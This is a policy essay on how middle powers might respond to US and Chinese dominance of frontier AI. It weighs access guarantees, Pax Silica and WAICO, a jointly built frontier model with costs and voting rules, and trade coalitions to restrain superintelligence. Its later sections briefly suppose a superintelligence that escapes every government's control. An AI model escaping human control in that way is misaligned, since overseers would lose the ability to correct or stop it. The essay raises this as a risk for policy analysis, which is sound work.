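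Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. If the premium is large, a country can trade its chokepoint for access to models. If it is small, the chokepoint still earns money, and people need chips to run cheap models too. But Taiwan was already investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, decades before AI companies needed its chips, so a country that starts looking for a chokepoint once progress is already fast will probably be too late. Countries therefore have to choose what to specialise in before they know which scenario they are in.

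A small premium also doesn't guarantee a choice of suppliers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, which differ in whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to produce them. In one, Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to make them. A buyer could easily switch between these companies, but if all of them were American, a single export order could stop the supply.

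The value of having the best models also depends on the use. A hospital may be able to read X-rays well enough with last year's model, while an agency defending a power grid may need a model as good as the attacker's. A government with limited bargaining power should therefore probably use it to guarantee access for its most sensitive work, and buy access for everything else on the open market.

### What an access guarantee would have to say

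Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies for middle powers: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing resources with each other, or hedging by combining several suppliers. Its main example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full technological independence and used its capital and energy to obtain American models and data centres. Chatham House considers the Emirates a valued but still dependent partner of the United States.

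Its term for doing this well is "informed dependence". The two governments should write down what each owes the other, including access, control over data, and the conditions under which either may suspend the arrangement. The customer should keep enough technical staff to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and it should maintain a way out in case circumstances change radically. Chatham House also advises bargaining at the point of alignment, while the supplier still wants something. The advice is sound, though it leaves most of the drafting to be done. A usable guarantee would need at least these clauses:

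1. The models supplied. A named model soon goes out of date, so the clause should refer to the best model the company sells to American customers and set a maximum delay. Forethought's version would give foreign companies the same commercial terms as American ones and give allied militaries comparable access to that of the US military.
2. The users covered. The clause should include everyone in the country, whatever their nationality, because the June order applied to foreign nationals as such.
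3. Price and capacity. A right to use a model is worth little if the company has no spare compute when the customer needs it.
4. Grounds for suspension. These might include misuse or a serious security breach, but not a dispute over tariffs. The clause should say who decides, and how much notice the customer gets.
5. The customer's duties. It might have to protect the model from theft, report incidents, and keep exporting the chips or minerals it promised.
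6. Testing. The customer's evaluators need access before deployment and after each significant update.
7. Exit. The company should keep an older model running for a fixed period and hand over data in a form that other suppliers can use.

The US government would have to sign as well as the company, because a company can't promise to disobey an export order. The guarantee would also need a quick remedy, since money paid after years of arbitration wouldn't help a country whose tax office had stopped working. A stronger remedy would be to keep a sealed copy of the model in the customer's territory and release it if the supplier broke the agreement, but the supplier would worry about theft. Without such a remedy, the customer would have to rely on its ability to withhold something in return.

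How much of this the supplier would accept also depends on why it is developing AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that expects advanced AI to decide wars will guard its best systems closely, including from third parties. One that mainly wants export income has much less reason to object to the clauses above.

### The American and Chinese offers

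The United States and six other countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, while Brookings counts 24. Members cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure, and hope to attract investment and reduce their exposure to Chinese pressure. When India joined in February, US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg said that signing meant saying no to "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

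A separate text, the AI Opportunity Partnership, had 35 signatories by August. It deals more directly with access, but its wording is loose. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "intend to work together" to expand access to compute and to advance trusted open and closed models. They also support regulation that promotes innovation and investment. No signatory commits to supplying a particular model or to continuing to supply it, so the statement would have given signatories no grounds to complain about a cut-off like the one in June.

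Washington increasingly expects loyalty in return for access. In October the State Department said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The earlier draft letter on "duplicative" initiatives doesn't mention China, so Brookings worries that US officials could apply the same condition to an initiative that middle powers built among themselves.

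China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began with 29 founding members in July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that it had 38 signatories by November and that its founding agreement was due to take effect on 26 November. No G7 or EU country was among the founders, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. One of its official objectives is to increase access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

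The concrete benefits so far are small. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If they all went to people from the 38 signatories, each country would get an average of about 26 a year. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the organisation's first summit called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and models, which suggests that membership doesn't yet provide it.

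China asks for less exclusivity than the United States does. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports that it invited the European Commission to join its AI alliance, even though the Commission had already signed Pax Silica for the EU. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States too, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Business Standard, attributes the difference to Washington already having a network of powerful allies, while Beijing still has to build one.

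China's open-weight models are worth more to most customers than WAICO membership, and a country can download them without joining anything. They nearly meet the exit clause of an access guarantee, since a government keeps any copy it has downloaded, but they don't meet the first clause, which covers later models. China has also given grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData figures in Business Standard, and borrowers may find it harder to refuse Chinese requests later. Neither the American nor the Chinese offer includes an access guarantee. Customers can choose better American technology if they trust that the supply will continue, or somewhat weaker Chinese technology that they can keep.

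### A customer with a contract is still dependent

Critics of this view argue that a contract changes the terms of a country's dependence but does not end it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples from military technology. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink in the area, and Ukraine could not compel him to. More recently, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Neither case involved a frontier model, but a country that uses American AI for defence would face the same problem. Gupta adds that every available strategy leaves some dependence, since even a country that builds its own systems needs foreign chips.

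A supplier can also use a customer's dependence to demand things that have nothing to do with AI. ECFR says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, warned in an interview with Tom Reed that a dominant power might want a customer's land, resources or a military base. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that trade ties are enough only while AI remains mainly civilian. Once countries need near-frontier models to defend themselves, they also need some strategic leverage over the supplier.

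Those who favour hedging reply that countries should aim to be able to change suppliers. Chatham House recommends that governments require systems from different companies to work together, set aside money for emergencies, negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance, and run only the most critical services on systems they control themselves. Brookings calls a similar approach "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps control of the most important parts of its AI system, such as its data and its ability to change cloud providers, and accepts dependence elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a group of middle powers able to switch to open-weight models could get better terms from both leaders, because their threat to leave would be credible.

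Some countries already hedge by working with both the United States and China. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain launched a platform in September built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal to buy advanced Nvidia chips. Kazakhstan has signed up to both American and Chinese initiatives and has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. Indonesia belongs to WAICO and also wants to work with the United States. But hedging takes skilled staff, costs more than using one supplier, and may make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House thinks it suits countries like Singapore and Japan, which can afford the extra cost. Washington's new demands for loyalty would make hedging harder even for them.

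Hedging also works best when the frontier premium is small, because a country can credibly threaten to switch if a Chinese open-weight model is nearly as good as the best American one. When the Chinese model is much worse, the threat is weak and losing access to the American model does the most damage. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies told Business Standard that Japan wouldn't reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". That saves money on routine work but leaves the most sensitive uses with American suppliers. If Japan lost access to those suppliers' models, its fallback for sensitive uses would be an older model or one it had helped to build.

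## The case for building a frontier model together

Supporters of the third view object that even with an access guarantee, the supplier or its government can still end the supply. They think third countries will remain dependent until there is a third source of frontier models. No middle power could afford to build one alone, so several would have to do it together.

Building a frontier model together would let AI keep advancing, as bargaining for access would, and would also add another supplier. But countries outside the project would depend on that supplier much as they now depend on the United States and China.

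### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) sets out the case in the most detail. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Proponents of a joint model argue that a country without its own frontier model must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy its data, restrict the service, keep the best capabilities at home or impose worse terms of trade. If it holds back to avoid these risks, it falls behind economically and militarily. Dependency is worse in public services because citizens can't switch tax offices the way a company can switch suppliers.

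Countries may not be able to rely on open-weight models instead of building a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues accept that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial uses, but they expect security agencies to press for an end to releases once the models become dangerous enough. They also point out that some licences forbid most military uses, though this is a weaker objection because a government under attack would probably ignore the licence.

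The economic case for pooling is that training a model costs the same for one country as for thirty, so sharing that cost saves every member money. The cost of running the model grows with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own use.

The memo's compute proposals are the hardest to carry out. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues expected five EU "gigafactories" to add more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That now looks too early, because the EU did not open its call for gigafactories, now seven, until 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Anton Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months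 to build, so few gigafactories are likely to be running before 2028.

By the memo's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who emigrated long ago, so it shows how many researchers the project could try to recruit, not how many would join. Members would also share the cost of having experts label training data, and companies might contribute private data in return for preferential access.

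Each member could contribute money, compute, data or staff. Licensing rights might be equal or depend on how much each member contributes. Appointed managers would run a few core facilities, and member states would oversee them. The founders would decide whether to license the finished model, run it centrally or publish it.

Abecassis and colleagues don't expect the project to match American spending in the short term. They recommend sharing the expensive first stage of training, then letting members adapt the resulting model for their own uses. The project would fund many small experiments and a few large training runs, and specialise in reliability, which hospitals and banks need before they trust an AI with important work. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that got close to the frontier while spending less.

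Leicht doubts that unconventional research can replace compute. He thinks that if a better method exists, an American lab with more chips and researchers will probably find it. That seems right for any method that takes large experiments to test. Reliability is a more promising speciality, but the owners of a reliable model some way behind the frontier would still depend on others for the most demanding work.

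### Who would join

The memo describes "AI bridge powers", which have talent, data and compute but can't keep up with the frontier alone. It names no members. *Digital swing states*, in the Hindustan Times, includes a proposal to combine Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese hardware.

ECFR proposes a looser club, started by the EU, whose members would run joint research programmes and open their data centres to each other. Canada, for instance, could pay a reasonable share of the cost of the EU's gigafactories and let Europeans use Canadian public compute in return. The club would leave regulation for later. It would also offer its AI to countries in the global south, giving them more bargaining power with American and Chinese suppliers. Governments would have to commit much less than they would to a joint laboratory, but someone would still have to pay to train a frontier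 model.

Leicht's ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because each still hopes for a good deal with Washington, so he would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. The US government could try to split even this group by offering one member new data centres or an exemption from export controls. To discourage members from leaving, Leicht would have them hand over most of their contribution at the start, with no right to take it back.

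### What it would cost

After the June 2026 cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* what a serious attempt would cost over four years. He warns that his figures could be off by a lot but is reasonably confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
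| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Early compute from rentals and public supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The staff budget averages roughly $20 million a person for only about 3,150 people. The project would have to pay in cash what American labs pay partly in shares, and compensate recruits for the shares they gave up. Leicht treats hiring from those labs as a mostly legal way to learn their methods. He expects this approach to become less effective as the labs divide up their knowledge internally.

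The memo's cost projections are much lower. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. But these figures cover one run and one cluster, while a lab needs several runs, many failed experiments and a staff. They are also uncertain, as the memo projects about $1.15 billion for a run in 2026 but notes that Anthropic's chief executive had forecast $5–10 billion. Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is still 13 to 15 times the projected cost of the 2028 cluster, which shows how much the memo relies on clever research to save money.

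Leicht's $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, about 17% of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The project could manage with less than these companies because it wouldn't have to serve billions of users. The EU, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, so they would pay about 0.5% of GDP a year. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would lower the share to about 0.35%.

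Delay makes the project more expensive, because chips become scarcer and the American labs move further ahead. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion. At that rate, a one-year delay brings the total to $700 billion, or about 0.7% of the smaller coalition's GDP a year. Even this may be too low, since he expects the price to reach around $1 trillion by the time governments agree to $600 billion.

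### Airbus and CERN

Supporters often cite Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as evidence that countries can carry out large technical projects together. Airbus combined public money, factories and engineers from countries whose aircraft makers couldn't compete with American ones on their own. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop an airliner, which entered service in 1974. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003.

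The British government left Airbus in 1969, but the project survived because France and West Germany kept funding it and Hawker Siddeley, a British company, stayed on to design the wings. An AI project might also survive a member's departure if the remaining members still had the money, chips and staff it needed. The first Airbus flew with American engines, which shows that a project can depend on American parts and succeed, provided the US government lets companies sell them. The US government has more reason to object to a frontier model than to an airliner, because a model that helps write tax software might also help attack foreign computer networks.

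Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, pooling their money and physicists, and its first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in 1959. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. These rules made sharing easier, since members had little reason to fear that a colleague would use the results to build a weapon or a business at home. Members of an AI project would have both fears, and they couldn't publish all their results without also giving them to rivals.

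Airbus and CERN also had more time than a joint frontier model would. An airline can fly an aircraft for decades, and a good accelerator stays useful even after someone builds a bigger one. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would rise 80-fold in the five years that CERN took to start its first large accelerator. The two projects therefore show that countries can share costs and work over many years, but not that they can do so fast enough to catch up with frontier AI.

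### Control inside the project

A jointly owned model would end a member's dependence only if its partners couldn't withdraw it. Suppose the EU, Canada and Australia pay in proportion to GDP and vote in proportion to what they pay. If the EU joins as a single member, it has about 84% of the votes. If EU countries join separately, Germany is the largest member, with about 20%. The table shows what the largest member can do alone. It can "dictate" if its votes are enough to pass a decision, and "block" if no decision can pass without them.

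| Largest member's share of votes | More than half needed | Two-thirds needed | Three-quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Germany, with EU countries separate) | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 35% | Neither | Block | Block |
| 55% | Dictate | Block | Block |
| 84% (the EU as one member) | Dictate | Dictate | Dictate |

Higher voting thresholds make it harder for one member to dictate decisions but easier for one member to block them. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has less than a fifth of the votes, but it can block the most important decisions because they need 85% of the vote.

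To help keep one member from dictating decisions, the founders could require a double majority, meaning most of the votes and most of the members. The EU would then need either Canada or Australia to agree. To prevent one country from blocking a decision, they could require several objectors, as the EU does in its Council, where a blocking minority normally needs at least four countries. They could also cap any member's votes, or give each member one vote, as CERN does. But if 29 separate members had one vote each, the 15 smallest contributors could decide what happened to a model that others had mostly paid for, and Germany might not pay on those terms.

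Some decisions need their own voting rules. No majority should be able to cut off a member that has kept its commitments, since members joined to escape that risk. Selling the model abroad or using it for war could require a high voting threshold. Pausing a dangerous training run should require a low one, since otherwise the largest member could force the run to continue. But with a low threshold, a foreign government could stop the project by pressuring only a few members.

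Votes also matter less if one country hosts the computers, because its government could seize the data centre that runs the model and ignore the vote. Members could guard against this by keeping complete copies of the model in several countries, with enough compute in each to run it, though each copy would be another target for thieves.

Leicht would set up the project like a private company and give its founders as much freedom as possible in running it day to day. Each government would appoint a senior politician, whom he calls a "czar", to explain its requirements to the lab and the lab's needs to the government. This should make decisions faster than a committee of ministers would. But the czars would need the right to inspect and stop training runs, or governments might own a model that only its developers controlled. Leicht would let countries that don't join fully pay for guaranteed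 access, but without full votes. They would be customers with a contract, in much the same position as under the second view.

### The main objections

Many critics think a joint project would be too slow. Leicht expects it to produce a basic model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model perhaps two years after launch. His timeline assumes governments have already agreed on members, money and sites. He argues that democracies can build quickly in a crisis, pointing to the liquefied gas terminals Germany built within ten months in 2022. But Germany could approve its own terminals, while a joint project would need several parliaments to agree before it could start.

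The next objection is cost. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The money for a joint project could pay for a lot of that work. Capital is also harder to raise outside the United States. Leicht explains that European projects rely more on public funds and cautious investors (*Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

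Supporters can reply that a frontier model is like a warplane, which governments buy for security and not for profit. Its value then depends on how likely a cut-off is. As a rough illustration, suppose a lasting loss of access would cost members 10% of GDP a year. A project that cost 0.5% of GDP a year and was certain to work would be worth it if members expected to be cut off more than 5% of the time. If the project had only an even chance of success, the figure would be 10%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a government that dismisses the project as too expensive is implicitly assuming a low risk of cut-off, a small loss or a high chance of failure.

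A cheaper project might still be useful. Brookings recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost. Abecassis and colleagues think that even a project that missed the frontier would leave members with trained staff, good datasets and better infrastructure. Leicht disagrees, arguing that if the United States locks down its best models, a slightly worse one won't protect anybody, and if it doesn't, buying American models is cheaper. A lab that follows the leaders would also find it harder to keep up once it couldn't observe their models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that with fast progress and a large frontier premium, labs may learn to prevent others from distilling their models, or training weaker models on their outputs.

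Leicht is right that a cheaper project wouldn't solve military inferiority. But he gives too little weight to the possibility of a temporary or partial cut-off, when even an older model would be much better than none. Open-weight models already provide some of this protection, so a cheap joint model would be worth paying for mainly if members wanted to supervise its training themselves or expected open-weight releases to end.

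The dependence on American chips is harder to overcome. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying them, and Leicht's plan needs about 3 million. If all seven EU gigafactories had 100,000 chips each and gave them all to the project, they would supply less than a quarter of that. The project would also need American coding agents at first, and Leicht says Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing competing ones. The US government could block sales of both the chips and the agents, impose tariffs or reduce intelligence cooperation.

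Leicht replies that Nvidia wants more customers and has influence in Washington, that American officials may not take the project seriously, and that members could use their own chokepoints to discourage a ban on chip sales. American officials would be least likely to stay indifferent once the project began to succeed, which is also when it would need more chips. But depending on chips is less risky than depending on a hosted model, because a ban on new sales would slow the project while the chips that members already had would normally keep working.

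The Substack writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests a cheaper first step, in which middle powers form a coalition to bargain for access and build a joint model only if bargaining fails. The US government would try to divide the coalition either way, so its members would find out whether it held together before spending $500 billion. This is sensible, although on Leicht's figures a year of bargaining would add at least $200 billion to the cost of the joint model.

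Finally, the project would add a third competitor to the AI race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible lab would attract researchers and push its competitors to behave better to keep their own staff. But they also urge governments to act before the opportunity closes, the same reasoning that makes existing labs hurry. Another frontier developer would mean more models to secure and another party that would have to consent to any agreement on restraint. But third countries would also gain bargaining power, because they could offer to slow down their own lab. Members could reduce the danger by promising in the founding treaty to accept any inspections and limits that the United States and China both accept.

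### What governments had committed by December 2026

According to ECFR, France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract public and private money for research breakthroughs, with the backing of 30 leading researchers. On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced a broader project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland were launching with the European Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

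EFAI will set up a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the first phase should mobilise more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering support. That is €160 million a year, less than 0.2% of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. One founding partner is AMD, an American chip company.

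The seven governments are considering providing 100 million graphics-processor hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night, or 0.4% of the chips in Leicht's plan. A public consortium, open to other states, would own the laboratory, but each country's participation still depends on its national procedures. The founders want to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. They haven't yet settled the licences for the lab's models and results. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

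Companies made separate promises at a summit in Paris the same week. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and that 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. The European Commission was still preparing a fund to invest in AI and semiconductor companies.

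No government outside the EU was among EFAI's founders. In October, Canada's AI minister called for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), but this did not commit Canada to a joint model.

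## The case for restraining the leaders through trade and market rules

Supporters of the fourth view think another frontier lab would make matters worse, because they consider the race itself the danger. They want third countries to use their combined trade to limit what American and Chinese companies build or sell. In the strong form, a coalition would try to stop everyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence. In the moderate form, members would keep out only models that had not passed safety tests.

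Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a system that could overpower its security forces. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty. A more detailed plan from ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, doesn't assume that either superpower will cooperate at first.

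### The Vassal's Wager

The plan starts from the position of a middle power that can't compete in the race or stop it alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the same researchers, calls such a country's usual choice the Vassal's Wager. The country allies with one superpower, hopes that this patron wins, and then relies on it to respect the country's sovereignty. For this to work, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, and avoid a devastating war with its rival. If each had a 70% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be only 34%. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the patron violated its sovereignty.

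Chatham House describes this alignment strategy more favourably, and it can work as long as the superpower needs its allies. The low odds come mostly from the race rather than the alliance. Leaving the alliance wouldn't help a country, because it would suffer just as much from a lost war or an uncontrollable AI if it were neutral. The Vassal's Wager is therefore an argument for stopping the race, if third countries can.

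### How the coalition would start and grow

Alfour, who co-wrote the plan, thinks that any G20 country could once have decided to lead a campaign against superintelligence by itself, but that this is now inconceivable. Similarly, an AI policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, and that this was a reason to build a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

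The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, countries could show each other that they were willing to act without taking on the burden of acting or provoking a superpower while they were weak. The EU has about 18% of world GDP but less than 6% of the world's people, and adding every other rich democracy outside the United States would still leave it far short on population. The EU and India together would just pass both thresholds. Without India, the coalition would need several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India could therefore demand large concessions for joining. It has signed Pax Silica but was not among the launch signatories of the September call.

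After that, outsiders would face three kinds of measures:

1. Trade restrictions would apply to all non-members. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to them and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. Penalties would follow if a country did dangerous AI research outside an agreed verification regime. They would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and, finally, complete economic isolation.
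3. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, on the ground that the most dangerous research is equivalent to an imminent armed attack.

Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and would all impose it at the same time. A superpower would then know what to expect, and its retaliation would fall on all members, not just whichever acted first.

The coalition is meant to push countries into a separate verification regime, not to carry out inspections itself. One such regime is set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The coalition could therefore start before the superpowers admit any inspectors, but its members would have to decide on penalties using whatever they could learn from outside.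 Satellites can find large data centres, as Miotti points out, but they can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying out. The planners hope that each superpower would eventually see that it could badly weaken the other by joining. China has more reason to join first, because it has far less compute and an agreement would stop the United States from winning. The US government might then see the coalition as a Chinese weapon, which would make it harder for US allies to remain members.

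The planners cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for trade restrictions. The convention limits trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997 partly because they feared losing sales. Trade rules can evidently help influence a superpower, but in this case the US government already mostly wanted what the companies were urging. It had helped write the convention, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985. Unlike the chemical companies, American AI companies would lose their main project under an agreement.

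The self-defence clause has less precedent. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and lawyers disagree about how far this covers attacks that haven't happened yet. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a similar forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect great powers to attack each other's AI data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Unlike the great powers, most members of this coalition would have no nuclear weapons to discourage a counter-attack.

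### Would superintelligence decide who rules?

The plan's harshest measures make sense only if its predictions about superintelligence are right. Its argument is that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so that country's lead can only grow, and it could eventually defeat every other country.

Faster research could turn the same lead in time into a much larger lead in capability. Suppose one lab is six months behind another, and the capability of both doubles every six months. The leader is then always twice as capable. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month and the follower stays six months behind, the leader becomes 64 times as capable. But the follower might narrow the gap by stealing the leading model, hiring its developers or training on its outputs. Research may also slow down when chips run short or when experiments take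 a fixed time, however clever the researchers are.

A large lead in AI would not automatically bring military victory either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, the jump in military capability would have to be sudden, since otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. Second, superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. To attack a nuclear power safely, a country would need to find or disable nearly all of that power's missiles, including those on submarines, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. A superintelligence might find a way to do this, but we have no evidence that it could do so quickly, and building sensors or interceptors takes factories and time.

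For most third countries, however, the nuclear condition doesn't matter. Canada and Brazil have no nuclear weapons, and the United States could already defeat either of them. Even without a military breakthrough, they could lose the ability to refuse American terms if American companies automated their economies. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists this among the dangers that would remain if AI progress levelled off early. This danger is a good reason to limit dependence on foreign AI, but a poor reason for embargoes, let alone attacks on data centres.

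The danger of losing control of superintelligence supports the strong form better, because an AI that no government controlled would threaten its owner too. This premise is uncertain too, and governments are far from sharing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that people who dismiss superintelligence see AI as an ordinary technological race that doesn't call for the kind of cooperation used to control nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials don't agree either. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, describes military victory as only one of three competing views of what it would mean to win.

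How much pressure the leaders need also depends on what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so outsiders would need penalties to change its mind. In a trust dilemma, both would rather stop, and each races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think informed governments would face a trust dilemma, since racing risks war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home. If they are right, reliable inspection would do more good than an embargo. The coalition's penalties matter most if at least one leader thinks it can win safely, but that leader would also be the most willing to bear them.

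### What AI people could still use

The strong form departs from the aim of advancing AI because it would halt progress towards the most capable systems. Its supporters answer that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also wants developers to build powerful tools. He objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, so his proposal would allow an AI that is excellent at designing proteins but can't run a company, or one that advises a doctor without acting alone.

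This is a reasonable answer for X-ray reading and tutoring, where existing models are already useful and companies could keep improving the software around them. It's less convincing for unsolved problems, since a more general system might cure diseases that narrow tools can't. A ban might also have to become stricter over time. Miotti expects better algorithms and chips to reduce the resources needed for superintelligence within a few years, possibly until monitoring becomes impossible. As those needs fell, inspectors would have to watch smaller data centres, including many that ordinary businesses use.

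In the first years, members might lose more from the coalition's import restrictions than from the ban on superintelligence. The United States and China would probably start outside the coalition, so a strict import rule would cut off hospitals in member countries from models that would count as safe under the verification regime. Members could limit this loss by exempting existing models or running open-weight models they had already downloaded, but each exemption would reduce the pressure on the superpowers.

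*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the option of steering AI development instead of restricting capabilities, for instance towards AI that helps defenders more than attackers. Third countries could fund some of this work without anyone's permission. Steering development would fit the aim of continued progress better than a ban, but it wouldn't prevent someone else from building superintelligence.

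### Admitting only tested models

The moderate form requires much less of everyone. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the proposal, which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made in an October article for Project Syndicate. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. These governments would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities, and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope the governments can agree on an agenda, including red lines for frontier development, by the Geneva summit in June 2027.

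The countries they name produce nearly 30% of world GDP, slightly more than the United States. A company that refused testing would therefore give up many customers, while testing is fairly cheap. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of evaluations would cost around $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million that Google's Gemini was thought to have cost to train. Testing is surely more demanding now, but even a $20 million programme would be less than 2% of the $1.15 billion that the Oxford memo projects a training run will cost in 2026.

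The proposal would require new laws almost everywhere. Among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Just 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on what it finds.

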